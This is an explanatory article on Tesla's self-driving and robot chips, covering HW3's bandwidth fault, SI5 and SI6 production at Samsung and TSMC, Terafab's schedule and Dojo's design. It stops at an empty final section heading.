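At 70 miles per hour a car travels almost a metre between two camera frames, so a delayed response is dangerous. Power use matters less in a car than in a robot, but it still reduces range. A car that uses 250 watt-hours per mile draws about 15 kilowatts at 60 miles per hour. Another 800 watts, the highest figure for SI5, would cut its range by about 5%. In traffic at 20 miles per hour the car draws only about 5 kilowatts, so the same extra load would cut range by about 14%.

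Cost is a stronger reason to keep an older chip in cars. Tesla installs the computer in every car, whether or not the owner pays for Full Self-Driving. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), a German news report, cites an estimate that about 300,000 owners of HW3 cars bought the package. There are four million such cars, so Tesla installed roughly 13 computers for each package sold. Tesla also earns money from subscriptions, and the computer runs simpler driver assistance too, but many owners would get little from an expensive chip. An Optimus robot, by contrast, can't work without its computer.

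A robot also has a harder job than a car. The Tesla news site Teslarati, as retold in IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026), points out that a humanoid must perceive its surroundings, plan a path, control many joints and interact with people at the same time. A car's network only has to steer, accelerate and brake. A car in trouble can often pull over, while a walking robot has to keep its balance even to stop. Small controllers can make the fastest corrections to the joints, so the main chip may not have to respond within a millisecond.

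Training needs far more memory per parameter than inference. Inference with 8-bit numbers needs one byte per parameter, while a common training method keeps about 16 bytes: the parameter itself in two formats, its latest adjustment and two running averages of earlier adjustments. SI5's 96 GB could therefore hold these values for about 6 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. Larger networks would have to be spread over several chips, and the links between them would then affect the speed as much as the chips do.

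### Is SI4 enough for driving?

Musk said at the December meeting that he was "very confident" SI4 could drive ten times as safely as a human, and perhaps eventually a hundred times. His main evidence is that the driving software on SI4 has become about ten times more efficient since early 2025. Musk said he had often thought the chip had reached its limit, and that each time the engineers doubled its performance again.

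He credits training for this, saying that the more computing Tesla puts into training, the more efficiently the network runs in the car. This is plausible, because longer training can often make a small network as good as a larger one trained for less time. It also means that SI5 could improve cars that don't contain it, if Tesla uses it in its training clusters, though past doublings don't guarantee another.

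Version 15 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla released in November, still runs on SI4, although Musk says its network has about ten times as many parameters as version 14's. It also leaves room for Reality View, a live picture of the car's surroundings that a neural network generates. Memory had looked like the obvious limit in June, when the latest version at the time already filled it.

These two reports are hard to reconcile unless parameters filled only a small part of the memory. If both versions use the same number format, version 14's parameters took up at most a tenth of the memory; otherwise, ten times as many wouldn't fit. Even if Tesla had switched from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, the share would have been at most 40%. The rest may have been intermediate results or other networks, some of which engineers could shrink or remove. So the full memory in June constrained that software,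 but it doesn't prove that SI4 had reached its limit.

Memory bandwidth may limit SI4 more than memory capacity does. Each chip can read 224 GB per second, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). At 36 frames per second, that is 6.2 GB per frame, well under half of the chip's 16 GB. As with SI5, a network that needs all its parameters for every frame would therefore reach the bandwidth limit before it filled the memory. If Tesla really cancelled AI4.5 because its new memory was too slow, the driving software probably has little bandwidth to spare on SI4 either.

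None of this is evidence of how safely SI4 can drive. Tesla says version 15 is a 25-fold improvement, but accounts differ on what improved. Faisal writes that it is supposed to be 25 times safer than its predecessor and notes that Tesla has published no supporting data. 凤凰网科技 describes a 25-fold improvement in handling critical safety scenarios, which is a narrower claim because a car could do much better in a set of difficult situations without having 25 times fewer crashes overall.

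Testing the claim of tenfold safety would take a lot of driving. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a car ten times as safe would have about one per 830 million. To show this with 95% confidence, Tesla would need roughly 2.5 billion miles without a death. It could get an answer sooner from less serious crashes, which are much more common. But only miles without a human ready to take over count. The 1.7 million people who now pay for Tesla's driver assistance are supposed to supervise it, so their record reflects the person and the software together.

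Tesla also considers SI4 sufficient for its robotaxis, including the Cybercab, a car it designed for driverless use. Robotaxis are better evidence of what SI4 can do than supervised driving, although a company can restrict a taxi fleet to suitable streets and weather, while private owners will expect to drive almost anywhere.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said on the October earnings call that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", as Lambert reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). Owners could then add their cars to the robotaxi network, according to IT之家. Tesla plans to start volume production of SI5 in the same quarter, but that chip is for robots and training, so the first private cars to drive unsupervised would have SI4.

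Even a disappointing safety record wouldn't show that the chip was at fault, because the cameras or the training could be the cause. Tesla could test this by running a much larger network in a data centre on recordings from its cars. The chip would be limiting the cars if the larger network made far fewer mistakes than the one on SI4, but a faster chip wouldn't help much if it made nearly as many.

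### What happened with HW3

Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019 and told buyers that their cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. It had said the same since October 2016 about cars with HW2 and later HW2.5, but then had to replace those computers with HW3 for people who had bought Full Self-Driving. Tesla charged up to $15,000 for the Full Self-Driving software. HW3 went into about four million Model S, Model X, Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla began replacing it with SI4 in 2023, but its German factory was still installing HW3 in the spring of 2024, according to WinFuture.

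In April 2026 Musk told investors that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", and called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. He proposed small factories in major cities to fit HW3 cars with a new computer and cameras. Electrek noted that he had made and then backed away from the same admission before, and doubted that the factories would ever exist.

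Six months later, owners still had no schedule. Shareholders could submit and vote on questions before the October earnings call. The question that ranked fifth, backed by 652,900 shares, was when HW3 owners would learn whether they could have a free upgrade and when Tesla would present a clear plan. Lambert reports that Tesla's head of investor relations read out nine questions, including some that ranked lower, and skipped this one. No analyst raised the subject either. Tesla did answer the question about unsupervised driving in customers' cars, a feature HW3 owners had also paid for.

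At the meeting on 3 December, an owner asked about HW3's low memory bandwidth. Musk said the effective bandwidth was about an eighth of SI4's, when the design should have given a third. He blamed a fault in the chip's network controller, which came from another company's design, and said it was like a hardware defect. He probably meant the circuits that move data around the chip. If they are too slow, the accelerators have to wait for data even when the memory works at full speed.

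The published figures fit this explanation. In 2019 Tesla listed HW3's bandwidth as 68 GB per second per chip, a little under a third of SI4's 224. An eighth of SI4's bandwidth is 28 GB per second, or about 40% of HW3's advertised speed. Electrek had put SI4 at 384 GB per second in April, but 224 is more likely to be right, because 384 would make HW3's planned share less than a fifth. At 36 frames a second, the fault would have cut the amount HW3 could read for each frame from 1.9 GB to 0.8 GB.

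Musk didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault. Electrek's report on the April call already put HW3's bandwidth at an eighth of SI4's, so Tesla probably knew by then that the chip fell well short of its specification. The cause given in December was new, because Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected.

Even without the fault, HW3 might not have been good enough. It would still have had less than a third of SI4's bandwidth and less than a third of its computing power (144 TOPS against about 500 for the two-chip computers). Musk's explanation accounts for part of the shortfall, but the original promise would have been a guess even if the chip had worked as designed.

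### What HW3 owners get

Musk said that owners who bought Full Self-Driving could transfer it free to a new Tesla with SI4 and would get a discount on the car. He did not give the size of the discount, a start date or detailed conditions. The offer doesn't help owners who want to keep their car, and Tesla announced no replacement computer at the meeting. WinFuture reports that AI4.5 had been considered the most likely part for such an upgrade, so its cancellation makes an upgrade less likely. Musk also left open whether HW3 cars, which run a reduced version called v14 Lite, would get version 15.

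Refunds would be expensive but not ruinous. Refunding all of the estimated 300,000 buyers at the top price of $15,000 would cost $4.5 billion, and many paid less. About 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined an initiative based in the Netherlands that is preparing legal action to get their money back and compensation for the lost value of their cars. Musk's statement could help them, because a court may treat a defective part differently from an honest misjudgement of how much computing power self-driving would need.

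### Could SI4 owners face the same problem?

Electrek (2025) argued that they would, because whenever Tesla launches a new computer, it gradually shifts its efforts to larger networks, which eventually stop fitting on the old one. Musk's decision to keep new cars on SI4 removes this pressure until cars start to get SI5, since Tesla has to make its best driving software work on the chip in the cars it is still selling.

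Tesla's upgrade plans are not clear evidence that SI4 has too little memory. In April Musk announced a version with 32 GB per chip instead of 16, which he called "AI4.1 or AI4 Plus" and which was presumably the chip later known as AI4.5. Electrek saw this as a sign that the existing memory was too tight. Musk said the reason was that SI4 used an old type of memory and that Tesla would eventually be the only reason to keep a factory open for it. Both explanations could be true. Electrek added that Musk has a commercial reason to call SI4 sufficient, since people might otherwise wait for SI5 before buying a car.

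SI4 is in a better position than HW3 was. Tesla made its HW3 promise years before it had software that could drive unsupervised, whereas it can test version 15 on SI4 today. But Musk hasn't said whether SI4 owners could upgrade if the chip fell short, and SI5 would be an awkward replacement because it may draw too much power and Tesla designed it mainly for robots. An HW3 owner who takes the discount would therefore be buying another car whose chip might fall short.

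## Who will make the chips, and when?

Samsung and TSMC will both make SI5, and Tesla expects volume production in the second quarter of 2027. Samsung is to make SI6 at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. Musk's plans imply that SI6 would follow in 2028, but Tesla has usually been late with chips it was still designing, so 2029 or 2030 is more likely. Terafab, the chip factory project of Tesla and SpaceX, probably won't make either chip in large numbers before 2029.

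### From design to volume production

At tape-out, the designer hands the finished layout to the foundry, which makes photomasks (plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip) and uses them to produce the first wafers. Engineering samples come next, then qualification with the customer and mass production, as Nam (2026) explains in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*. Each round of samples is slow because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the plant.

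If the samples have a serious fault, the designer corrects the layout and the foundry makes new masks and new wafers. This is called a re-spin, and it typically delays the chip by four to six months. Once the design works, the foundry starts trial production on the real production line. It measures the yield and tries to raise it.

| Stage | SI5 | SI6 |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Complete | Under way in June 2026 |
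| Tape-out | April 2026; Samsung's version by July | Not announced |
| Samples | Musk showed one in April 2026 | None |
| Trial production | Reported at Samsung's Taylor plant in September 2026 | None |
| Volume production | Expected in the second quarter of 2027 | Estimates run from 2028 to 2030 |

The sample Musk showed in April doesn't fit neatly into this sequence. It is marked "KR 2613", which Tom's Hardware takes to mean that it was packaged in the 13th week of 2026, at the end of March. Musk announced the tape-out more than two weeks later. Since a wafer takes about three months to make, the sample's design must have gone to a foundry around the turn of the year. It was probably an earlier version of the chip, made to find faults before the final tape-out. That would be good for the schedule, because Tesla would already have been testing silicon when it finished the design.

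### SI5 from two foundries

In July 2025 Musk planned for TSMC alone to make SI5, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona. By October he had added Samsung. TSMC is to use a 3 nm process and Samsung a 2 nm one.

Musk says the two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". As with SI6 and SI6.5, the logic can stay the same, but the physical layout has to change. Each foundry supplies its own library of small standard circuits and its own memory cells, so Tesla's engineers have to check signal timing in both versions. The circuits that connect the chip to its LPDDR memory are especially hard to move between foundries because they depend on the electrical behaviour of individual transistors.

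Tesla also pays for two sets of masks, each costing tens of millions of dollars at these nodes, and has to test and qualify both versions. One version may still run faster or hotter than the other. Tesla can either set its software to suit the slower version or treat the two as different products.

Apple did something similar in 2015, when Samsung and TSMC both made the A9 processor for the iPhone. The two versions had different die sizes, and some owners worried that one drained the battery faster. Apple said battery life in actual use differed by 2–3%. Tesla's versions could differ more because they are nominally a full node apart, but Apple's experience suggests that customers may hardly notice.

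Tesla gets a second supplier in return. If one foundry has yield problems, the other can still deliver. Having two suppliers helps Tesla negotiate prices. TSMC also has many customers competing for its advanced lines.

Samsung's version reached tape-out by July 2026, about three months after Musk's announcement. James Kim, a Samsung Foundry engineer, shared the news on LinkedIn and wrote that the Taylor plant would make the chip on Samsung's latest 2 nm process. He deleted the post after the press covered it, and Samsung declined to comment on its customers.

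### Has trial production started in Texas?

Samsung has probably started making SI5 wafers at its plant in Taylor, Texas, but only on a small scale. *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026), published in September by the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that production had begun. Samsung had planned to open the plant fully around November, but began early because demand for AI chips had risen and its 2–4 nm lines in South Korea were already full. It wanted to finish checking the yield by the end of the year and begin regular deliveries in 2027. A second article on the site, *消息称特斯拉AI5芯片已在三星得州工厂试产，采用2nm工艺* (2026), traces the news to industry sources quoted by the Seoul Economic Daily.

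On 9 November, however, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gave a later date and named SI6 as the chip the plant would make. Both dates could be right if Samsung ran a few wafers through part of the line in September and plans to start the whole plant in December. SI6 can't be the chip in trial production, because Tesla hasn't announced a finished design for it.

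SI5 wafers that Samsung started in September would be finished around December, which fits its plan to check the yield by the end of the year. If Samsung instead started the first wafers in December, they would be finished in March, leaving it at most three months to meet Musk's target. TSMC's version might then have to supply most of the early chips.

### The Samsung contract

In July 2025, Samsung disclosed a contract worth about $16.5 billion that runs to the end of 2033. Samsung didn't name the customer at first, but Musk said it was Tesla and that the Taylor plant would be dedicated to SI6. He called that figure a bare minimum and expected actual output to be several times higher.

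Recent reports disagree about which chip Samsung's $16.5 billion contract with Tesla covers. IT之家 and 快科技 connect it with SI6, while 金融界 describes SI5 as the plant's core product. The contract was originally for SI6, since Musk still wanted TSMC to make all of SI5 when Samsung announced the deal. Neither Tesla nor Samsung has said whether Samsung's SI5 orders count towards the $16.5 billion.

快科技 lists three versions of Samsung's 2 nm process that SI6 might use: SF2A for cars, SF2P for higher performance, and SF2Z, which delivers power through the back of the chip so that the wires on the front can carry signals. SF2Z could make SI6 faster or more efficient, but it also differs most from the ordinary 2 nm process that Samsung would gain experience with by making SI5.

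TSMC is to make SI6.5, the improved version of SI6, on a 2 nm process in Arizona. TSMC originally planned to start 2 nm production there towards the end of the decade, although it has been trying to speed up its Arizona plants. If Tesla insists on 2 nm production in Arizona, production of SI6.5 may have to wait until the factory is ready.

### What Terafab is supposed to make

According to its website, Terafab will put "logic, memory and advanced packaging under one roof". Chip companies usually do these separately. TSMC makes processors, for instance, while SK hynix makes the memory on Tesla's SI5 sample. A shared site could save time when engineers need to change a chip and its package together. Tesla would also depend less on memory makers that prefer to sell to data centres.

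The project has two sites in Texas. 凤凰网科技 reports that in April 2026 Tesla started building a research plant next to its car factory near Austin, and that it expects to start installing equipment there in the first half of 2027. The main factory is planned for Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Musk says it will be the largest single building in the world.

If all goes well, the first test chips would appear in June 2027. That leaves little time after the equipment arrives, because a wafer on an advanced process takes about three months to make. Tesla could meet the date with a simpler test chip with fewer layers, but it wouldn't show that Terafab can make an SI5.

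Terafab's target for volume production slipped from the third quarter of 2028 to the end of that year within six weeks. Musk gave the earlier date on a SpaceX conference call on 20 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He called that schedule "very aggressive" and said he put "big error bars" on it.

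Experienced chipmakers have needed longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Samsung announced its Taylor plant in 2021, planning to open it in the second half of 2024, and now expects mass production in 2027. Samsung's delay was partly due to a lack of customers, a problem Terafab shouldn't have, but neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced chip factory.

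Terafab's stated goal is to produce enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power. If they were all SI5s drawing 800 watts, the highest figure reported for that chip, Terafab would need to make 1.25 billion a year. With 130 dies on a wafer and 60% of them working, that would take 16 million wafers, about as many as TSMC could process in all its factories in 2024.

The money known so far is small compared with the one-terawatt goal. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes the project as a $16.8 billion bet. That would pay for roughly one advanced factory, since Samsung's first estimate for Taylor was $17 billion. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) points out that Tesla gave neither a cost nor a full construction schedule at the December meeting. One terawatt is an ambition for the distant future, not a sound basis for predicting how many chips Tesla will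 have in 2029.

### Intel's part, and why SI6 is not on its process

Intel, Terafab's partner, can supply the manufacturing process and experienced staff that Musk's companies lack. The process is 14A, the planned successor to Intel's current 18A. The "14" stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, though this is again a label rather than a physical measurement. Intel needs the partnership too. In 2025 it warned investors that it might stop developing 14A if it couldn't find a major outside customer.

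The November slides put SI6 on a 2 nm class process. 快科技, following Tom's Hardware, concludes that Tesla doesn't plan to make the chip on 14A at Terafab in the 2030s. This would be sensible, because Tesla has a contract with Samsung until 2033 and Samsung's plant is already standing. A move to 14A would require a new physical design and another round of samples, on a process that delivers power through the back of the chip. By the time Terafab had a good yield, Tesla might prefer to spend that effort on SI7.

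But the slides give only one process for SI6, and production can move later. Terafab's website lists AI5, AI6 and D3 as chips for production there "at terawatt scale". The page uses the old names, so it is probably older than the slides. In April, Mujtaba wrote that Tesla wanted to move its own chips to Terafab once the factory was complete, while remaining a large customer of TSMC and others. Samsung is the first manufacturer of SI6 and, on present evidence, the only one, but Tesla hasn't publicly ruled out Terafab.

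### A joint plant with TSMC?

TSMC has confirmed only that it is in talks, though some October headlines gave the impression that it was about to build a plant with Musk. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said on 15 October that the company was evaluating possible cooperation with Terafab, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* that this was the first time either side had publicly acknowledged the discussions.

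*Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* both report Wei's condition that TSMC run the factory. The condition is unsurprising because TSMC's business depends on process knowledge that it doesn't share. It would be hard to reconcile with Intel's role, since Intel competes with TSMC for foundry customers. The two companies could work in separate buildings, but TSMC's part would then be close to an ordinary TSMC plant in Texas with Musk's companies as its main customers.

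Such a plant would probably be the quickest way for Tesla to get more advanced chips from Texas, but Tesla would give up much of the control that Musk wants from Terafab. No agreement was public by early December.

### Musk's dates for SI5

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | SI5 in about 18 months, around the end of 2025 | Tesla was still designing the chip at the end of 2025 |
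| July 2025 | Design "just finished"; volume production around the end of 2026 | Tape-out came nine months later, in April 2026 |
| November 2025 | A few units in 2026; enough for car production lines in mid-2027 | Musk showed a sample in April 2026 |
| July 2026 | High volume around mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Volume production around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

The July 2026 date comes from an earnings call covered by 황 (2026) in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*. On the same call, Musk said Samsung and TSMC were investing tens of billions of dollars in Texas and Arizona. In June, IT之家 had put volume production in the second half of 2027, a little later than Musk's dates.

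The expected date slipped by about 18 months between June 2024 and November 2025 and has barely moved since. Tesla gained 45 days before tape-out, partly by dropping features, but that is small compared with the earlier delay. Still, a forecast that holds for a year while a chip goes through tape-out and into trial production deserves more trust than one made early in the design.

Tesla's earlier chips followed the same pattern. In October 2018, when the HW3 chip already worked, Musk said all new cars would have it in about six months, and he was right to within weeks. In April 2019 he said its successor, now called SI4, was about two years away, but it reached customers in early 2023, nearly four years later.

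AI4.5 is a more recent warning that Tesla's planned chips may not reach production. Tesla announced it in April 2026 for production in mid-2027, with about 10% more computing power and memory bandwidth than SI4, according to 刘 (2026) in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*. Less than eight months later, Tesla had reportedly cancelled it at the design stage, even though it was a modest upgrade to a chip the company had been making for years.

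SI5 could reach volume production in the second quarter of 2027 if neither version needs a re-spin. One re-spin would push the affected version into the second half of the year. Even a foundry that starts volume production in June may deliver most of the year's chips in the autumn. That would still suit Optimus, which Musk doesn't expect to build at scale until around the fourth quarter.

### SI6 in 2028, or in 2030?

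In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla was aiming for a nine-month design cycle for SI6 and its successors. This means that a new design would be ready every nine months, with several teams working on different generations at once. It can't mean that Tesla would design each chip from scratch in nine months, since SI6 was already in its early stages when he spoke. Nvidia also overlaps generations to bring out new data-centre chips about once a year, but it has far more chip engineers.

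Different ways of estimating the date for SI6 give very different answers.

| Basis | SI6 in volume production |
|---|---|
| Nine months after Musk's current date for SI5 | First quarter of 2028 |
| IT之家, from the nine-month cycle and a later date for SI5 | Second half of 2028 |
| Mujtaba, for SI6 and SI6.5 together | 2027–2029 |
| Tom's Hardware, as retold by 快科技 | 2029–2030 |
| Four years after SI5, like the gaps between HW3, SI4 and SI5 | 2031 |

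SI4 took nearly twice as long as Musk predicted in 2019, and SI5 will have taken twice as long as he predicted in 2024 if it arrives on his current schedule. The two dates based on the nine-month cycle are about 15 to 21 months after December 2026. If that wait also doubles, the dates become mid-2029 to mid-2030, which agrees with Tom's Hardware. Two chips are a very small sample, but Tesla has no others whose early forecasts can be compared with a nearly complete result.

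SI6 could take less time than SI5 because it keeps the same general layout, so Tesla can reuse circuits, software and packaging. Tesla also has to prepare it for only one foundry at first. Samsung will have made SI5 on a 2 nm process in the same plant, and the faults it fixes there should help with SI6. AI tools can also do some of the work of laying out and checking circuits, but they don't shorten the three months a wafer spends in the factory.

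But Tesla's engineers have a lot to do at once. Besides SI6, they are working on Dojo 3, and Tesla is considering a low-power chip for cars to fill the gap left by AI4.5. SI6.5 would add another physical design. SI6 also has an arrangement of on-chip memory that Tesla didn't test in SI5, and it needs LPDDR6, which is newer than LPDDR5 and initially harder to buy.

Yield is a further risk. Nam writes that Kim's post supports a market assumption that Samsung's 2 nm yield has passed 60%. That sounds comfortable, but a yield means little without the size of the die. Foundries usually start a new process with small phone processors. Suppose the 60% is for a phone chip of 110 square millimetres. SI5 is about four times as large, so with the same density of defects its yield would be:

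0.60^(430/110) ≈ 0.14

Only 14% of half-reticle dies would be free of defects, or about 18 per wafer instead of 78. At an illustrative $20,000 per wafer, the silicon for one working chip would cost about $1,100 instead of $260. Tesla could still use many of the defective dies by switching off their faulty sections, and Samsung's yield should improve by the time it makes SI6. Even so, the 60% figure is weak evidence that Samsung can make Tesla's chips cheaply in 2027.

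Even at the lower yield, a million chips a year would take about 57,000 wafers, or fewer than 5,000 a month, which a large plant can handle. Low yield would therefore make each chip more expensive for Tesla before it stopped production of Optimus.

The memory shortage affects Tesla's costs more than its supply. A million SI5 chips would use about 0.2% of the world's annual DRAM output, so Tesla can probably get enough memory if it is willing to outbid data-centre companies.

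The next public milestone will be SI6's tape-out, which would come around January 2027 on a nine-month cycle. If Musk's current date holds, SI5 will have taken 12 to 14 months to go from tape-out to volume production. At that pace, Tesla would have to tape out SI6 by about October 2027 to make it in volume in 2028.

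## What was Dojo, and why did Tesla stop and restart it?

Dojo was a computer that Tesla designed to train the neural networks for its cars. Its D1 chips exchanged data with their neighbours much faster than Nvidia's chips could, but they had very little memory. Tesla began producing Dojo in 2023 but kept expanding its Nvidia clusters. In August 2025 Musk shut the project down, saying Tesla shouldn't split its resources between two chip designs. Five months later he restarted it, this time for computing in space. His reason for stopping made sense, but the first Dojo had also fallen well short of Tesla's promises.

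### A grid of small computers

Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led the project, presented Dojo in August 2021 at AI Day, a Tesla event for recruiting engineers. According to TweakTown's transcript, his team first worked out how far a signal can travel in one tick of a 2 GHz clock, which is half a billionth of a second. They drew a box of that size and filled it with wiring, arithmetic circuits, a processor core and 1.25 MB of SRAM. The result, which they called a node, is a small but complete computer that can pass data to the next node in one tick.

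A D1 chip has 354 nodes in a flat grid, and 25 D1s in a five-by-five square form a tile about a foot across. Tiles connect edge to edge, so the grid continues across them. Tesla planned to put 12 tiles in a cabinet and ten cabinets in a full system, called an ExaPOD.

| | D1 chip | Tile | ExaPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consists of | 354 nodes | 25 D1 chips | 120 tiles |
| Compute, 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.36 PFLOPS | 9 PFLOPS | 1,100 PFLOPS |
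| SRAM | 440 MB | 11 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Bandwidth across all four edges | 8 TB/s | 36 TB/s | – |
| Power | 400 W | 15 kW | 1.8 MW |

Most of these figures come from two slide decks that Tesla engineers presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2022. *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, by Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma, describes the chip, and *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, by Chang, Kurian and colleagues, describes the whole system. The power figures come from *Tesla Project Dojo Overview*, a 2021 post by the engineer James Hamilton on the blog Perspectives. Only 10 of a tile's 15 kilowatts go to the chips, and voltage regulators and other overhead use the rest.

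Unlike most AI chips, D1 was no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so the shorter format only saved memory.

### What the fast links made possible

A D1 could exchange data with neighbouring chips more than ten times as fast as Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip in 2021. Engineers normally avoid splitting one layer of a neural network across many chips because the chips then spend too much time waiting for each other, but they could do it much more freely on Dojo.

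Fast links also saved memory, because the system needed only one permanent copy of the parameters. Chang and colleagues explained how training would work:

1. Before training starts, the system divides the parameters among the tiles.
2. It also divides each batch of training examples, so every tile works on different ones.
3. Just before a layer runs, each tile fetches the parameters it lacks from the others.
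4. The tiles run the layer, and the next layer's parameters arrive in the meantime.
5. Each tile deletes the parameters it borrowed, which frees its SRAM.
6. For some layers, it is better to leave the parameters divided. Each tile then calculates part of every result, and the tiles add the parts together.

GPU clusters can use a similar scheme, but slower links make all this copying more costly.

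The advantage shrank with distance. Neighbouring D1s were linked at 2 TB/s within a tile, but at only 0.9 TB/s between tiles. A message across the whole system could take about 30 hops and used capacity on every link along the way. Tesla added shortcuts through an ordinary Ethernet switch, which cut the route to about four hops but carried at most 50 GB/s. Sending 100 MB would take 0.05 milliseconds between neighbouring chips in the same tile and at least 2 milliseconds through the switch.

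So the software had to place related data close together. It also had to do work that most processors do in hardware, because the designers left out virtual memory and other features that are hard to extend to a million nodes. Venkataramanan said Tesla's compiler would handle the placement with minimal changes to users' programs. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* was sceptical and reported that Tesla's presenters had admitted in the question session that they hadn't solved the software problem.

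### How many tiles does a model need?

D1 had no direct connection to external memory. An A100 did slightly less 16-bit arithmetic than a D1 but came with up to 80 GB of HBM, about 180 times as much memory.

With a common training method that keeps 16 bytes per parameter, one D1 could hold about 27 million parameters. Larger models had to be spread over many chips:

| Parameters | Memory for training | Dojo tiles, using SRAM only | 80 GB A100s |
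|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 11 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 102 | 14 |

The 102 tiles for the largest model are 85% of an ExaPOD and would draw about 1.5 megawatts. The table also leaves out the intermediate results of training.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dojo, because training a 70-billion-parameter model on 14 A100s would take years, and a company that wants to finish in weeks needs thousands of chips anyway. But 3,000 A100s would have a total of 240 TB of memory, while the 3,000 D1s in an ExaPOD had 1.3 TB of SRAM.

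Tesla addressed this with the Dojo Interface Processor, a card with 32 GB of HBM at the edge of the grid. Each tray of six tiles had 20 of these cards, for a total of 640 GB. With them, the 70-billion-parameter model would fit on two trays instead of 17.

The cards helped more with memory capacity than with bandwidth. Each card could read 800 GB/s, and the 150 D1s on a tray shared a total of 16,000 GB/s, or about 107 GB/s per chip. An 80 GB A100 has about 2,000 GB/s to itself. To stay busy, a D1 therefore had to do about 3,400 operations for every byte it fetched from the cards, compared with about 150 for an A100. The middle tiles on a tray had no cards of their own, so they had to fetch data through neighbouring tiles.

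Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* says that Tesla at first couldn't move data fast enough to make good use of the D1s, and that it created the cards to help fix this. But Venkataramanan had already described interface processors with shared memory in 2021, so the cards weren't entirely an afterthought.

Tesla accepted so little memory because Dojo was meant for image networks. Many of those were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and a three-by-three filter has only about 37,000 parameters, but it uses each one a million times on a million-pixel image. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, written in mid-2023, called the architecture great for this purpose but not useful for large language models, because they depend heavily on memory bandwidth.

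Hamilton had reached much the same conclusion in 2021. He thought Tesla knew its workload well and was probably safe "as long as workloads characteristics don't change greatly". The workload did change when Tesla's driving networks came to rely heavily on transformers, like language models. This didn't make Dojo useless, because a transformer for driving is much smaller than a large chatbot, but it removed part of the reason for building such an unusual machine.

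Video caused another bottleneck because ordinary processors have to decode each clip and prepare its frames before a network can train on it. Chang and colleagues showed that one of Tesla's models needed several times as much of this work as a single host computer could do. Tesla designed a network card so that additional servers could prepare the data and send it straight to the tiles.

### From presentation to production

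Musk first mentioned Dojo in 2019. At the 2021 presentation, Tesla had one working tile, which had arrived the week before and was running on a lab bench with limited cooling. Venkataramanan promised four times the performance of existing systems at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt and a fifth of the floor space. At the time, Tesla was training its networks on Nvidia chips and had about 10,000 GPUs in three clusters, according to Data Center Dynamics.

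By its second AI Day, on 30 September 2022, Tesla had installed a first cabinet and was building one tile a day, according to *Tesla's Dojo, a timeline*. It aimed to finish an ExaPOD in the first quarter of 2023 and planned seven in Palo Alto. At a tile a day, one ExaPOD would take four months and all seven more than two years.

Tesla's performance claims had grown too. *Tesla AI Day 2022* (McLellan, 2022) reports that Tesla said four Dojo cabinets could replace 72 racks with more than 4,000 GPUs for auto-labelling, in which a network labels the training data. If those GPUs were A100s, they had about three times the peak performance of the four cabinets, so Dojo would have needed to use about three times as large a share of its peak to match them. That is possible, because SemiAnalysis says GPUs run far below their peak when training convolutional networks. If the GPUs were Nvidia's older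 V100s, the two systems had similar peaks and the claim is less remarkable. Tesla didn't publish a benchmark that would let outsiders check.

Tesla missed its date for the ExaPOD. SemiAnalysis reports that Tesla was supposed to increase production several times in 2022 but couldn't because of problems with the chips and the system. Tesla's *Q2 2023 Update* (2023) announced the start of production in July 2023 and said the company was "hopeful" that Dojo would satisfy its "immense neural net training needs".

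Byrne reports that Tesla expected Dojo to reach 13 exaflops by the end of 2023 and 100 exaflops by the end of 2024. Reaching 100 exaflops would take about 276,000 D1s, or 92 ExaPODs. Making that many at a tile a day would take 30 years, so Tesla would have had to build about 20 tiles a day to finish in 18 months. No published figure shows that Dojo reached either target.

### What Dojo did alongside Nvidia's chips

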